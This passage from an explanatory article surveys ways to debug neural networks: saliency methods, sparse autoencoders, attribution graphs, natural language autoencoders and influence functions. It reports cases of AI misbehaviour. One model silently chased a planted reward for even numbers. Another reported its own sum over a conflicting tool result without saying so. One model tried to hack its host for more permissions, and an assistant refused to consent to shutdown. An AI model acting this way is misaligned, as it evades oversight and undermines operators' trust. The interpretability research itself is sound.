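which is the slope of the output as that feature changes. For the wolf score it is 0.5 for fur and 3 for snow. For an image, software computes a slope for every pixel and displays them as a heat map, also called a saliency map.

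A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it is misleading where the output has levelled off. If we multiply every number in the wolf formula by ten and turn the score into a probability with the usual S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), the husky in the snow scores 15 and its probability of being a wolf is almost 1. Without the snow, it scores −15 and the probability is almost 0. But the curve is so flat at 15 that the gradient for snow is only about 0.00001, which would suggest that snow hardly matters.

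Integrated gradients deal with this by adding up the slopes along a path from a baseline input x′, often a black image, to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the baseline to the real photograph and passes through the steep part of the curve. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the baseline and the photograph. With a baseline of no fur and no snow, snow gets 0.86 and fur 0.14. The method's weakness is that the attributions depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline were an empty snowfield, snow would get zero, because it is the same at both ends of the path. For the same reason, black pixels get zero with a black baseline, even if the model relies on them.

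LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only the model's outputs. It divides an image into patches, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the model on each copy z. It then fits a simple linear model g to the results by minimising

Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where π(z) gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many patches. The coefficients of g are the explanation. Without the penalty, LIME would recover the weights 0.5 and 3 from the original wolf score exactly. Most networks aren't linear, so the coefficients depend on how fast π falls with distance and on which copies the software happened to draw. A photograph with grey holes is also unlike anything in the training data, and the model's response to it may reveal little about its response to real photographs.

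Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Let N be the set of all n features and v(S) the output when only the features in S are present. Feature i gets

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

This is the average change in output from adding feature i, over every possible order of adding the features. Let v be 1 when the original program answers "wolf" and 0 otherwise. Adding snow changes v from 0 to 1 whether or not fur is present, and adding fur never changes v, so snow gets 1 and fur gets 0.

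An exact calculation for 20 patches takes more than a million runs, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Defining what it means for a feature to be absent is harder. Software can replace the absent feature with values that usually accompany the features that are present, but this may give credit to a feature the model ignores. If pine trees always appear with snow, a photograph known to contain pines has a higher expected wolf score. The pines would then share the credit with the snow, even though their weight in the formula is zero.

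### Clever Hans

A heat map covers one input, and a person looking through thousands may miss a pattern. A study of horse photographs offered a way to address this problem.

This fault is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that Hans relied on the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face. Machine-learning researchers use the name for a model that gets right answers from an unintended cue.

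*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that recognised horses well in a standard collection of photographs. Heat maps of the pixels that influenced its decisions were often brightest in a corner, away from the horse. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a small text tag there naming their source. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it classified a car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto the picture. The test photographs carried the same tags, so relying on them raised the classifier's score.

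The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it. Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank the maps to a common size, linked each one to the maps most like it, and used these links to group the maps into clusters. The classifier had relied on the horse and rider in some clusters and on the tag in others. A person could then look at a few clusters instead of thousands of maps.

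Domino, the slice-discovery method described earlier, also clusters images, but it looks for groups that the model gets wrong. The tagged horses would not have stood out to it, because the classifier labelled them correctly. Clustering images by what the model used can find a fault before it causes an error, but only if the cue appears on a heat map. A cue such as the overall brightness of an X-ray has no particular location and might not form a recognisable cluster.

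### Features inside a language model

Highlighting the important words in a prompt explains less about a language model, because its answer may depend on an intermediate step that isn't in the text. The model's own account of its reasoning can also be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. The model's answer described the method taught in schools, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the researchers' analysis of its activations showed that one part of the computation estimated the sum at roughly 92, another computed that its last digit was 5, and the two together gave 95.

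Analyses like this belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computation inside a network. Individual neurons are poor units of analysis because most respond to several unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives an example with three neurons: the first and second firing together might mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". The first neuron fires for both cats and chairs, so its activity alone does not distinguish them.

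A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate such combinations. Let h be the list of activations at one point in the model. The autoencoder converts h into a much longer list z, and then tries to rebuild h from it:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are parameters that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* explains, training minimises a combination of reconstruction error and a penalty on the size of the entries in z:

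‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The penalty makes nearly all the entries zero for any given text. Each entry is a feature. Researchers read the passages that activate it most and then guess at a name. Astral Codex Ten describes researchers finding that a feature they had taken to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection. Different teams also got different features from the same model.

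An attribution graph shows how features affect each other on the way to one particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to stand in for the parts of the model that process information at each word. They left attention, which moves information between words, as it was in the original run, and added "error nodes" for whatever the features failed to reproduce. With attention and a few other quantities held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

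effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The researchers drew an arrow for each effect, deleted the arrows and features that contributed little to the output, and grouped related features by hand.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to "Austin". To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

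### Working through a wrong answer

In 2024 Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, studied a well-known mistake by Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Transluce had used a language model to write a short description of each of the 458,752 neurons in the network's processing layers, so it could search for the active ones by topic. Neurons associated with Bible verses and with dates, particularly September 11, were active on the question. In both settings 9.11 comes after 9.8, since verse 11 of a chapter follows verse 8 and September 11 follows September 8. When Transluce switched these neurons off, the model answered correctly, and its accuracy on other decimal comparisons also rose.

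The improvement on other numbers is an important part of the evidence, because the question has only two possible answers and almost any disturbance that changes a wrong answer will make it right.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a different kind of mistake. When asked to name a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image classification that he did not write. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model responded that it could not confidently name a paper, which raises the question of why it didn't do the same for Karpathy.

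The researchers had already found that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the model something, and that features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. Features for a familiar person or a known answer suppress it, which lets the model answer that Michael Jordan plays basketball. Several of these "known answer" features were weakly active on the Karpathy question. Apparently, the model recognised the name, and this suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model could not reliably name a paper by Karpathy.

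The researchers tested this explanation in both directions. When they suppressed the "known answer" features on the Karpathy question, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. When they activated the same features on the Batson question, the model invented an answer. But the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. In a related test, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They also studied individual prompts, so a developer cannot tell from this case how many invented papers have the same cause.

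Anthropic researchers used a newer tool on a closely comparable problem in 2026. A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, consists of two copies of a language model. One copy, V, turns a list of activations h into a written description, and the other, R, tries to recover the activations from the description alone. Training makes the following as small as possible on average:

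‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a version of the odd-number request from the previous section that included a line of code rewarding even numbers. The model almost always answered with an even number, such as 42, whereas it always gave an odd one without the line of code. It never mentioned the reward, but the autoencoder's descriptions did, and some also included a suspicion that the prompt was a test.

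To test whether this representation affected the answer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, took the difference, and added it to the model's activations at a single point in the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the change was larger than when they added a random vector. The edit only replaced "reward" with "penalty", so it could not have worked just by making the model more likely to repeat a word from the new description. However, the behaviour was brittle. In another experiment, the researchers tried to change the rhyme in a poem from "rabbit" to "mouse", and the method worked only about half the time.

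Unlike the paired-copy test of Højmark and colleagues, this method let the researchers study an instance of reward-seeking without fine-tuning the model under study. However, the autoencoder's descriptions contained false claims about the text in the model's context at a substantial rate, which did not fall much during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes instead of trusting the details.

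### Testing an explanation

In all of these cases, the researchers tested a plausible cause by changing it and looking at what happened to the output. If snow explains why the program called a husky a wolf, removing the snow should change the answer, and removing something else of similar size should not. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this part of their definition of the field by requiring explanations to be causal and falsifiable.

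Researchers can also use intervention to answer the regress argument of Durán and Jongsma, who asked why a doctor should believe a program that explains another program. If the explanation is that a classifier relied on a source tag, someone can remove the tag and run the classifier again, so the doctor does not need a third program to check the second. This works best when the cause is visible in the input. Changing a feature inside a network requires more trust in the tools, because the feature may not match its label.

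Astral Codex Ten describes a case in which feature labels could mislead. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to get more permissions. When it did, features for "security risk" and "unsafe code pattern" were active. Suppressing these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had been contributing to thoughts such as "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it". A developer whose monitor only recorded which features were active might have concluded that they were driving the behaviour and chosen the wrong repair.

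Interventions can mislead too. If suppressing a feature has no effect, the model may have another route to the same answer, such as the direct path from Dallas to Austin. A very strong intervention may change the answer by disrupting more than its target feature. Lindsey and colleagues point out that their intervention method guaranteed that some of the effects they measured on other features would agree with the graph, so they give most weight to effects on the model's output.

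Some published explanations have not had this test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to use a code tool on a sum whose answer is 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An attribution graph showed that an "ends in 91" feature from the model's own earlier calculation had outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool result. The graph matches what the autoencoder suggested, which makes the account more credible, but the researchers do not report suppressing the "91" feature to see whether the model would then report the tool's answer.

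### The criticism and the replies

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that developers should stop expecting much from mechanistic interpretability and spend less on it. They point out that meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing molecules. Large models are also complex systems, with countless weak connections between their parts, and may not contain any step-by-step process that a person could follow.

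They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to use must leave things out. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, nobody would have needed such a large model. The explanation is likely to omit the unusual cases where failures are most dangerous. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a similar position, that as systems become more complex, faithful explanations of them do too, until the explanations are useless.

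The critics also point to the field's record. In one test, saliency maps hardly changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so the maps could not have been showing what the network had learned. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded to other kinds. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the neurons involved in a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but those neurons explained the model's performance less well when the format of the task changed slightly. AI Frontiers, which published the criticism, recounts that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and that Google DeepMind gave them lower priority in March 2025.

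The argument about size is persuasive against any promise to explain a whole model in a paragraph, but much weaker against explaining one error. A programmer can fix a crash by finding one bad line in a million-line program without being able to summarise the program. Similarly, the source tag was enough of an explanation to predict what would happen to a picture of a car. The point about unusual cases still applies, because a cause found on one input may not operate on the next. A developer therefore learns more from Transluce's result on other decimals than from its result on 9.11 alone.

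Whether models contain processes that people can follow is partly a question of fact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. The evidence so far supports this for some outputs. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. When the method works, they say, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, although checking it takes longer. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla took months, but it used different tools on a different model, so the times are not directly comparable.

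The poor result on harmful intent is weaker evidence about debugging than it first appears. A developer who already knows what to look for can collect labelled examples and train a probe, which may well beat a sparse autoencoder. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simple tools are good for testing a hypothesis, but expect that thinking of the right hypothesis will often be the hardest part. Their graphs are meant to help developers think of it. Controlled experiments, covered in a later section, are needed to test whether such tools reveal unknown bugs more often than ordinary testing does.

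Hendrycks and Hiscott also do not want developers to rely on test scores alone. They recommend representation engineering, in which researchers study patterns of activity across many neurons and change them directly, for example to make a model more honest. The disagreement is partly about which level of a model to examine. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gives broader reasons for looking inside models, including that the law requires some decisions to be explainable.

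The two sides agree more about safety than the title of the criticism suggests. Lindsey and colleagues warn that an audit with their present method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so finding nothing should only slightly reduce suspicion of a model. An explanation that holds up when tested by an intervention is good evidence about the failure it explains, but even many such explanations do not show that the rest of the model is safe.

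### Where the model learned it

Even a correct account of the computation does not explain how the model came to compute that way. Heat maps can show that the model uses the source tag to recognise a "horse", but someone has to look through the training photographs to learn that the tag appeared on many pictures of horses and few pictures of other subjects.

The gap is larger for a language model, whose training data nobody could read in full. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic describes a geometry problem on which the model repeatedly calculated the correct area, 24, and then wrote 48. An attribution graph traced the wrong answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model processed the problem statement. This fits the idea that the model had memorised an answer, though the card reports no intervention on the feature. The graph did not show why the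 model would have memorised a wrong answer. The explanation came from the training records, where the problem had the wrong label, so training had rewarded the model for answering 48.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 also sometimes replied in Russian or another language to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it. For one prompt that mentioned vodka, the descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They guessed that some fine-tuning examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and later found such examples in the training data. The descriptions suggested what to look for, but could not identify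 the examples or show how much each contributed to the behaviour.

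## The view that errors must be traced to training examples: influence functions

Claude Opus 4.6 answered 48 to the geometry problem because the training records had the wrong label. Suppressing the "say 48" feature would repair one model, but the next model trained on the same records could learn the same wrong answer unless a developer corrected the label. Researchers in training data attribution generalise from cases like this. A network's parameters come from its data, apart from the influence of its starting values and training settings, so these researchers look for the cause of an error in the training examples that shaped the parameters.

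This argument doesn't apply to some bugs, such as a coding error that freezes a layer, because the fault is not in the data.

For the remaining bugs, a training example counts as contributing to an output if training without it would have changed the output. A developer can measure this change, called the leave-one-out effect, by removing the example, retraining the model and comparing the two outputs. But measuring it for 50,000 examples would mean training 50,000 more models. An influence function instead estimates the effect from the model the developer already has.

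### Cook's distance

Statisticians faced this problem long before neural networks became common. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trace the idea to work in the 1970s and 1980s by Dennis Cook and others on linear regression, which fits a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) to data. One unusual observation can tilt the whole line. Cook's distance measures how far the fitted values move when observation i leaves the data:

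Dᵢ = Σⱼ (ŷⱼ − ŷⱼ₍₋ᵢ₎)² / (p s²)

Here ŷⱼ is the fitted value for observation j, ŷⱼ₍₋ᵢ₎ is the fitted value after refitting without observation i, p is the number of coefficients, and s² is the estimated variance of the errors. For linear regression, some algebra gives the same number without any refitting:

Dᵢ = eᵢ² / (p s²) × hᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)²

The residual eᵢ is the gap between the observed value and the line. The leverage hᵢ is the share of an observation's fitted value that comes from the observation itself. It is high when few other observations have similar inputs. A point with unusual inputs that lies exactly on the line has a residual of zero, so removing it does not change the line.

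The simplest regression fits a single constant, the mean. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the mean is 4, every leverage is 1/5 and s² is 12.5. Cook's distance is 0.9 for the value 10, 0.225 for the value 1 and zero for the value 4. A statistician would look first at the 10, which might be a typing error or the most informative observation in the set.

Koh and Liang note that most early work used small datasets, such as one with 24 observations, and focused on exact solutions. Neural networks have no such exact solutions, so Koh and Liang used an approximation from the same literature.

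### Deriving the influence function

Suppose the parameters θ̂ minimise the average loss over n training examples:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

If one example z gets a small extra weight ε, the new best parameters θ̂_ε minimise R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Each example starts with a weight of 1/n, so setting ε to −1/n removes z.

The gradient is zero at a minimum, which gives the optimality condition

∇R(θ̂_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂_ε) = 0

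Write Δ for the shift in the parameters, θ̂_ε − θ̂. If the shift is small, a first-order Taylor expansion around the old parameters gives

[∇R(θ̂) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂)] + [H + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂)] Δ ≈ 0

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how strongly the data hold each parameter in place. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ was already a minimum, and the product of ε and Δ is small enough to drop. This leaves

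Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

By the chain rule, the change in the loss on a test example is the gradient of that loss multiplied by the shift in the parameters. Per unit of extra weight, the influence of z on the test loss is therefore

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

and removing z should change the test loss by about −(1/n) × I(z, z_test).

With this sign convention, a positive influence means that extra weight on z would raise the test loss, so z is harmful. A proponent, which here means an example that promotes the correct answer, has a negative influence. Readers have to check the convention in each paper. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, define the score by the effect of removing z instead of giving it extra weight, so they drop the minus sign. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence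 Functions*, keep the minus sign but track the log-probability of an answer instead of its loss. In both papers, a positive score marks a proponent.

The training gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) in the formula is the pull that z exerts on the parameters, and it is close to zero for an example that the model already fits well. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into movement. If the loss curves 100 times less in one direction than in another, the same pull moves the parameters 100 times as far in that direction. The loss curves less in directions that few other examples constrain. The test gradient ∇L(z_test, θ̂) determines how much the movement changes the loss on the test example.

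Koh and Liang showed why these factors are needed with a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Many training images of 7s made the model less likely to recognise a test image of a 7, because it treated them as very different from that image. Without the Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help and every 1 appeared to hurt. A search for the most similar training images would also have missed the harmful 7s.

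### The mean of five numbers

The values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 show how good the approximation is. With the loss ½(θ − z)², the gradient for a value z is θ − z and the Hessian is 1. At the mean of 4, the gradient for the value 10 is −6, so its influence on the mean is +6. Removing the 10 means setting ε to −1/5, so the estimated change in the mean is −1.2. The mean of the other four values is 2.5, so the true change is −1.5.

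Now take a test point at 3. Its loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the loss by −1.2. The true loss falls to 0.125, a change of only −0.375. The same calculation for the other values gives:

| Value removed | Change in mean, predicted | Change in mean, true | Change in test loss, predicted | Change in test loss, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | +0.75 | +0.6 | +1.031 |
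| 2 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.625 |
| 3 | +0.2 | +0.25 | +0.2 | +0.281 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.375 |

The formula underestimates how far the mean moves because it uses the curvature of all five losses. Removing a value leaves only four, so the mean moves 1.25 times as far as predicted. The formula also gets the change in test loss wrong because it treats a curve as a straight line. The predicted fall of 1.2 from 0.5 would give a loss of −0.7, which is impossible for a squared loss. The loss actually falls until the mean reaches 3, then rises as the mean continues down to 2.5.

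The predictions have the right signs and rank the values correctly from most helpful to most harmful. But they make the 10 look twice as important as the 1, when removing the 1 changes the test loss almost three times as much as removing the 10. The approximation is least reliable for influential points, which are the ones a developer wants to find. Using influence scores to draw up a shortlist, then retraining without the examples on it, is safer than treating the scores as measurements.

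The error shrinks in large datasets, where one example moves the parameters very little. If each of the five values occurred 1,000 times, the predicted and true effects of removing a single 10 would agree to within a tenth of a per cent. But adding up the predictions for all 1,000 of the 10s would again give a change in the mean of −1.2 instead of −1.5. Koh and Liang recognised this limit and left open how to estimate the effect of a whole group, such as the patients from one hospital.

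### Checks against retraining

Koh and Liang tested their estimates by removing examples and retraining. They trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and chose a test image it misclassified. They then removed, one at a time, the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that image. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. These conditions favour the formula, because the loss has a single minimum and removing any one of the 55,000 images moves that minimum only slightly.

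Neural networks break the assumptions of the derivation. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions, where the inverse Hessian would predict movement the wrong way. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. Koh and Liang set λ to 0.01 and tested the predictions for a convolutional network's 100 most influential training images. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86.

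This was encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters. Koh and Liang also retrained it for 30,000 steps from its existing parameters instead of from scratch, which probably kept the new network closer to the old one. More recent studies, discussed in a later section, have raised doubts about the accuracy of influence functions on larger networks.

In a third check, Koh and Liang tested the formula on the support vector machine, an older type of classifier. Its loss has a kink, where the slope changes abruptly and the second derivative is uninformative, and the formula greatly overestimated the influence of training examples. Koh and Liang then replaced the kink with a smooth curve in the influence calculation, without retraining the classifier on the smoothed loss. The correlation between the formula's estimates and the results of actual retraining rose to 0.95.

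### Four children and other experiments

In their best-known experiment, Koh and Liang planted a fault in medical data. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 American hospitals to predict whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, which left three readmissions among four children. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

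The fault was not obvious from the logistic regression's coefficients, even though there is only one for each feature and anyone can read them all. Of the 127 features, 14 had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child. Koh and Liang picked a misclassified child at random and computed the influence of every training patient on that error. The four children in the training data each had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. The three who had been readmitted pushed the model towards its mistake, and the fourth pushed against it. A related calculation, which estimates the effect of changing a feature instead of removing a patient, showed that the "child" feature accounted for much of the four children's influence.

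The four patients stood out because only they had the "child" feature. Almost nothing else in the data constrained that feature's coefficient, so multiplying their gradients by the inverse Hessian in the formula gave a large change in the coefficient.

The experiment supports attribution over reading a model's weights, even when the model is simple enough to read, but it is less clear that it supports attribution over measurement. Koh and Liang began with a child whom the model had misclassified, and a developer who compared accuracy by age would have found the problem too. The four children's records were all correct. The fault came from the absence of 20 other children, whom an influence function cannot score because they are not in the training data. To repair the model, the developer would have to understand why the four mattered so much and then collect records from more children, rather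 than delete the records with the worst scores.

A second planted fault was closer to the wrong label in the Opus 4.6 records. Koh and Liang took 4,147 training emails labelled as spam or legitimate and flipped the labels of a random 10%. They then simulated a reviewer who checks emails in order of priority and corrects any flipped label. To set the order, they used the influence of each email on its own loss, which approximates how much worse the model would do on the email if it had not trained on it:

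∇L(z, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

In linear regression this is proportional to the squared residual times the leverage, which is Cook's distance without its correction for high leverage. Over 40 repetitions, a reviewer who followed this order repaired the dataset with fewer checks than one who started with the emails that had the highest training loss or checked emails at random. The method needed no test data.

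Randomly flipped labels are probably easy to find, because most similar emails still have correct labels that conflict with the wrong one. The software that labelled X-rays as pneumonia when the report ruled it out made the same mistake repeatedly. Wrong labels of that kind can be consistent with each other, so individual errors may not stand out.

Koh and Liang also used influence to compare two models. They trained a support vector machine and the top layer of a large pretrained image network to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. Both models correctly classified one test photograph of a fish, so accuracy on that image could not distinguish them. The support vector machine relied on training photographs with similar pixels, of which those of fish mostly helped and those of dogs mostly hurt. The most helpful photographs for the pretrained network showed the distinctive markings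 of clownfish, but some other very helpful ones were of dogs.

The researchers then altered training photographs to make the pretrained network fail. For each of 591 test images that the network had classified correctly, they used an influence calculation to choose pixel changes to training photographs, and then retrained. Altering one of the 1,800 photographs flipped the prediction for 57% of the test images, and altering ten flipped all but one. This is good evidence that the calculation identifies causes, because the changes chosen with it had the predicted effects, although the researchers retrained only the top layer. The changes were invisible to a person, so inspecting training data by eye can miss faults.

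### Avoiding the Hessian

The formula is hard to use on large models because the Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues has roughly 7 million parameters, so its Hessian would have almost 50 trillion entries and take up nearly 200 terabytes.

Software can avoid storing it, because the formula needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient. Multiplying the Hessian itself by a list of numbers v is cheap. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v, and software can compute it for one example in about the same time as an ordinary gradient. The inverse then comes from repeating such products:

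s_j = v + s_{j−1} − H s_{j−1}

starting from s₀ = v. With a single parameter, a Hessian of 0.5 and v equal to 1, the successive values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and they approach 2, which is v divided by 0.5. The method works only if the curvature is scaled to be no more than 1 in any direction. Koh and Liang estimated H at each step from one randomly chosen training example instead of all of them. For the digit classifier, ten runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate results.

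To trace an error, software first computes the product of the inverse Hessian and the test example's gradient, so that it does this long calculation only once per test example. It then scores each training example by multiplying the result by that training example's gradient.

Even this method was too slow for language models. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, an accurate answer often takes thousands of steps, and the calculation must be repeated for every new output. Before Grosse and colleagues' work, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to had about 300 million parameters.

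### The Kronecker approximation

Grosse and colleagues replaced the repeated products with an approximate Hessian that software can invert directly. The approximation, eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), starts from the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a version of the Hessian with no negative curvature.

The approximation first ignores interactions between layers, so that software can handle each layer separately. Suppose a layer has M inputs and P outputs, and therefore M × P weights. The gradient for the weight from input i to output j is aᵢgⱼ, where aᵢ is the value of the input and gⱼ is the gradient at the output. The curvature linking that weight to the weight from input k to output l is the average of aᵢaₖgⱼgₗ over the data. The approximation treats the inputs and the output gradients as if they were independent:

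average(aᵢaₖgⱼgₗ) ≈ average(aᵢaₖ) × average(gⱼgₗ)

Software then needs only a table A of averages for pairs of inputs and a table S for pairs of outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its exact curvature matrix would have 16 trillion entries, while the two tables together have 17 million. Inverting each table separately inverts the whole approximation. If V is a gradient arranged as a P × M matrix, its product with the inverse is S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

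The method described so far is K-FAC, an approximation from 2015 that researchers first used to speed up training. The tables A and S define a set of directions in which the weights can move, and K-FAC estimates the curvature in each direction by multiplying one number from A by one from S. EK-FAC improves on this with the eigenvalue correction, which keeps the directions but measures the curvature in each one as the average squared gradient in that direction. Software then adds the damping constant to each of these values and divides by the result. Fitting EK-FAC to a model takes a lot of computation, but a developer has to do it only once and can then investigate any number of outputs.

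Retraining a language model to check the estimates was impractical, so Grosse and colleagues compared them with a more local target, the proximal Bregman response function. It trains the finished model further to lower the loss on one extra example, with a penalty for changing the model's other outputs or moving its parameters. On small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC agreed with this target about as well as the repeated products did, and it took far less time when there were several outputs to explain. Both agreed with the target better than a plain product of the two gradients, which leaves out the Hessian. They did not test how closely the local target matches real training.

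Scoring every training text also requires a gradient for each one, and for the largest models, calculating them all would take as much computation as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues first tried to narrow the search to the 10,000 texts whose words best matched the output, using a version of BM25, a standard text-search score that gives more weight to rare words. This biased the results because it excluded texts that express a similar idea in other words. They therefore compressed the calculations for hundreds of outputs to fit in memory together, which let them score texts for all those outputs in one pass through the training texts. For most of their experiments, they scanned at least 10 million passages, a fraction of the pretraining data.

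### What the language models drew on

Grosse and colleagues studied four pretrained models, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, to find out whether a language model's answers repeat a few training texts or combine many. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the output. But no single passage had much influence. An influence of 1 means that one extra copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. In the 52-billion-parameter model, values above 0.1 were rare, and no passage reached 1 for any of the eight outputs plotted. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* concludes from this that the models do not appear to recite individual examples word for word.

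This makes debugging harder than in the case of the wrong label. When hundreds or thousands of texts each contribute a little to an answer, a developer will rarely find one bad text whose removal would fix the problem.

The influential passages changed with the size of the model. In one exchange, a user asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refused, saying it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the exchange, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its subject. For the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a ship's computer seems lonely and the crew are about to leave it. Another influential passage for that model showed a man close to death in a desert.

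Mathematics followed the same pattern. For the solution to a word problem about selling hair clips, an influential passage for the smallest model was about a legal dispute over the clips on a lift cable. The top passages for the largest model worked through mathematical problems. The researchers also translated two of their English exchanges into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, English passages had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size.

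Unexpectedly, a passage had a noticeable influence only if the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the answer. If the model completes "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington", a text that names Washington first and his office afterwards should get a score near zero, even though it states the same fact. A developer who searched the data for every statement of a fact would therefore collect many texts that, by this measure, had almost no influence on the model's answer.

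When the models played a role, the most influential training passages described similar behaviour, such as a fictional computer trying to survive. Grosse and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were imitating texts rather than planning. That is plausible, but a list of influential texts does not show what the model computes when it answers.

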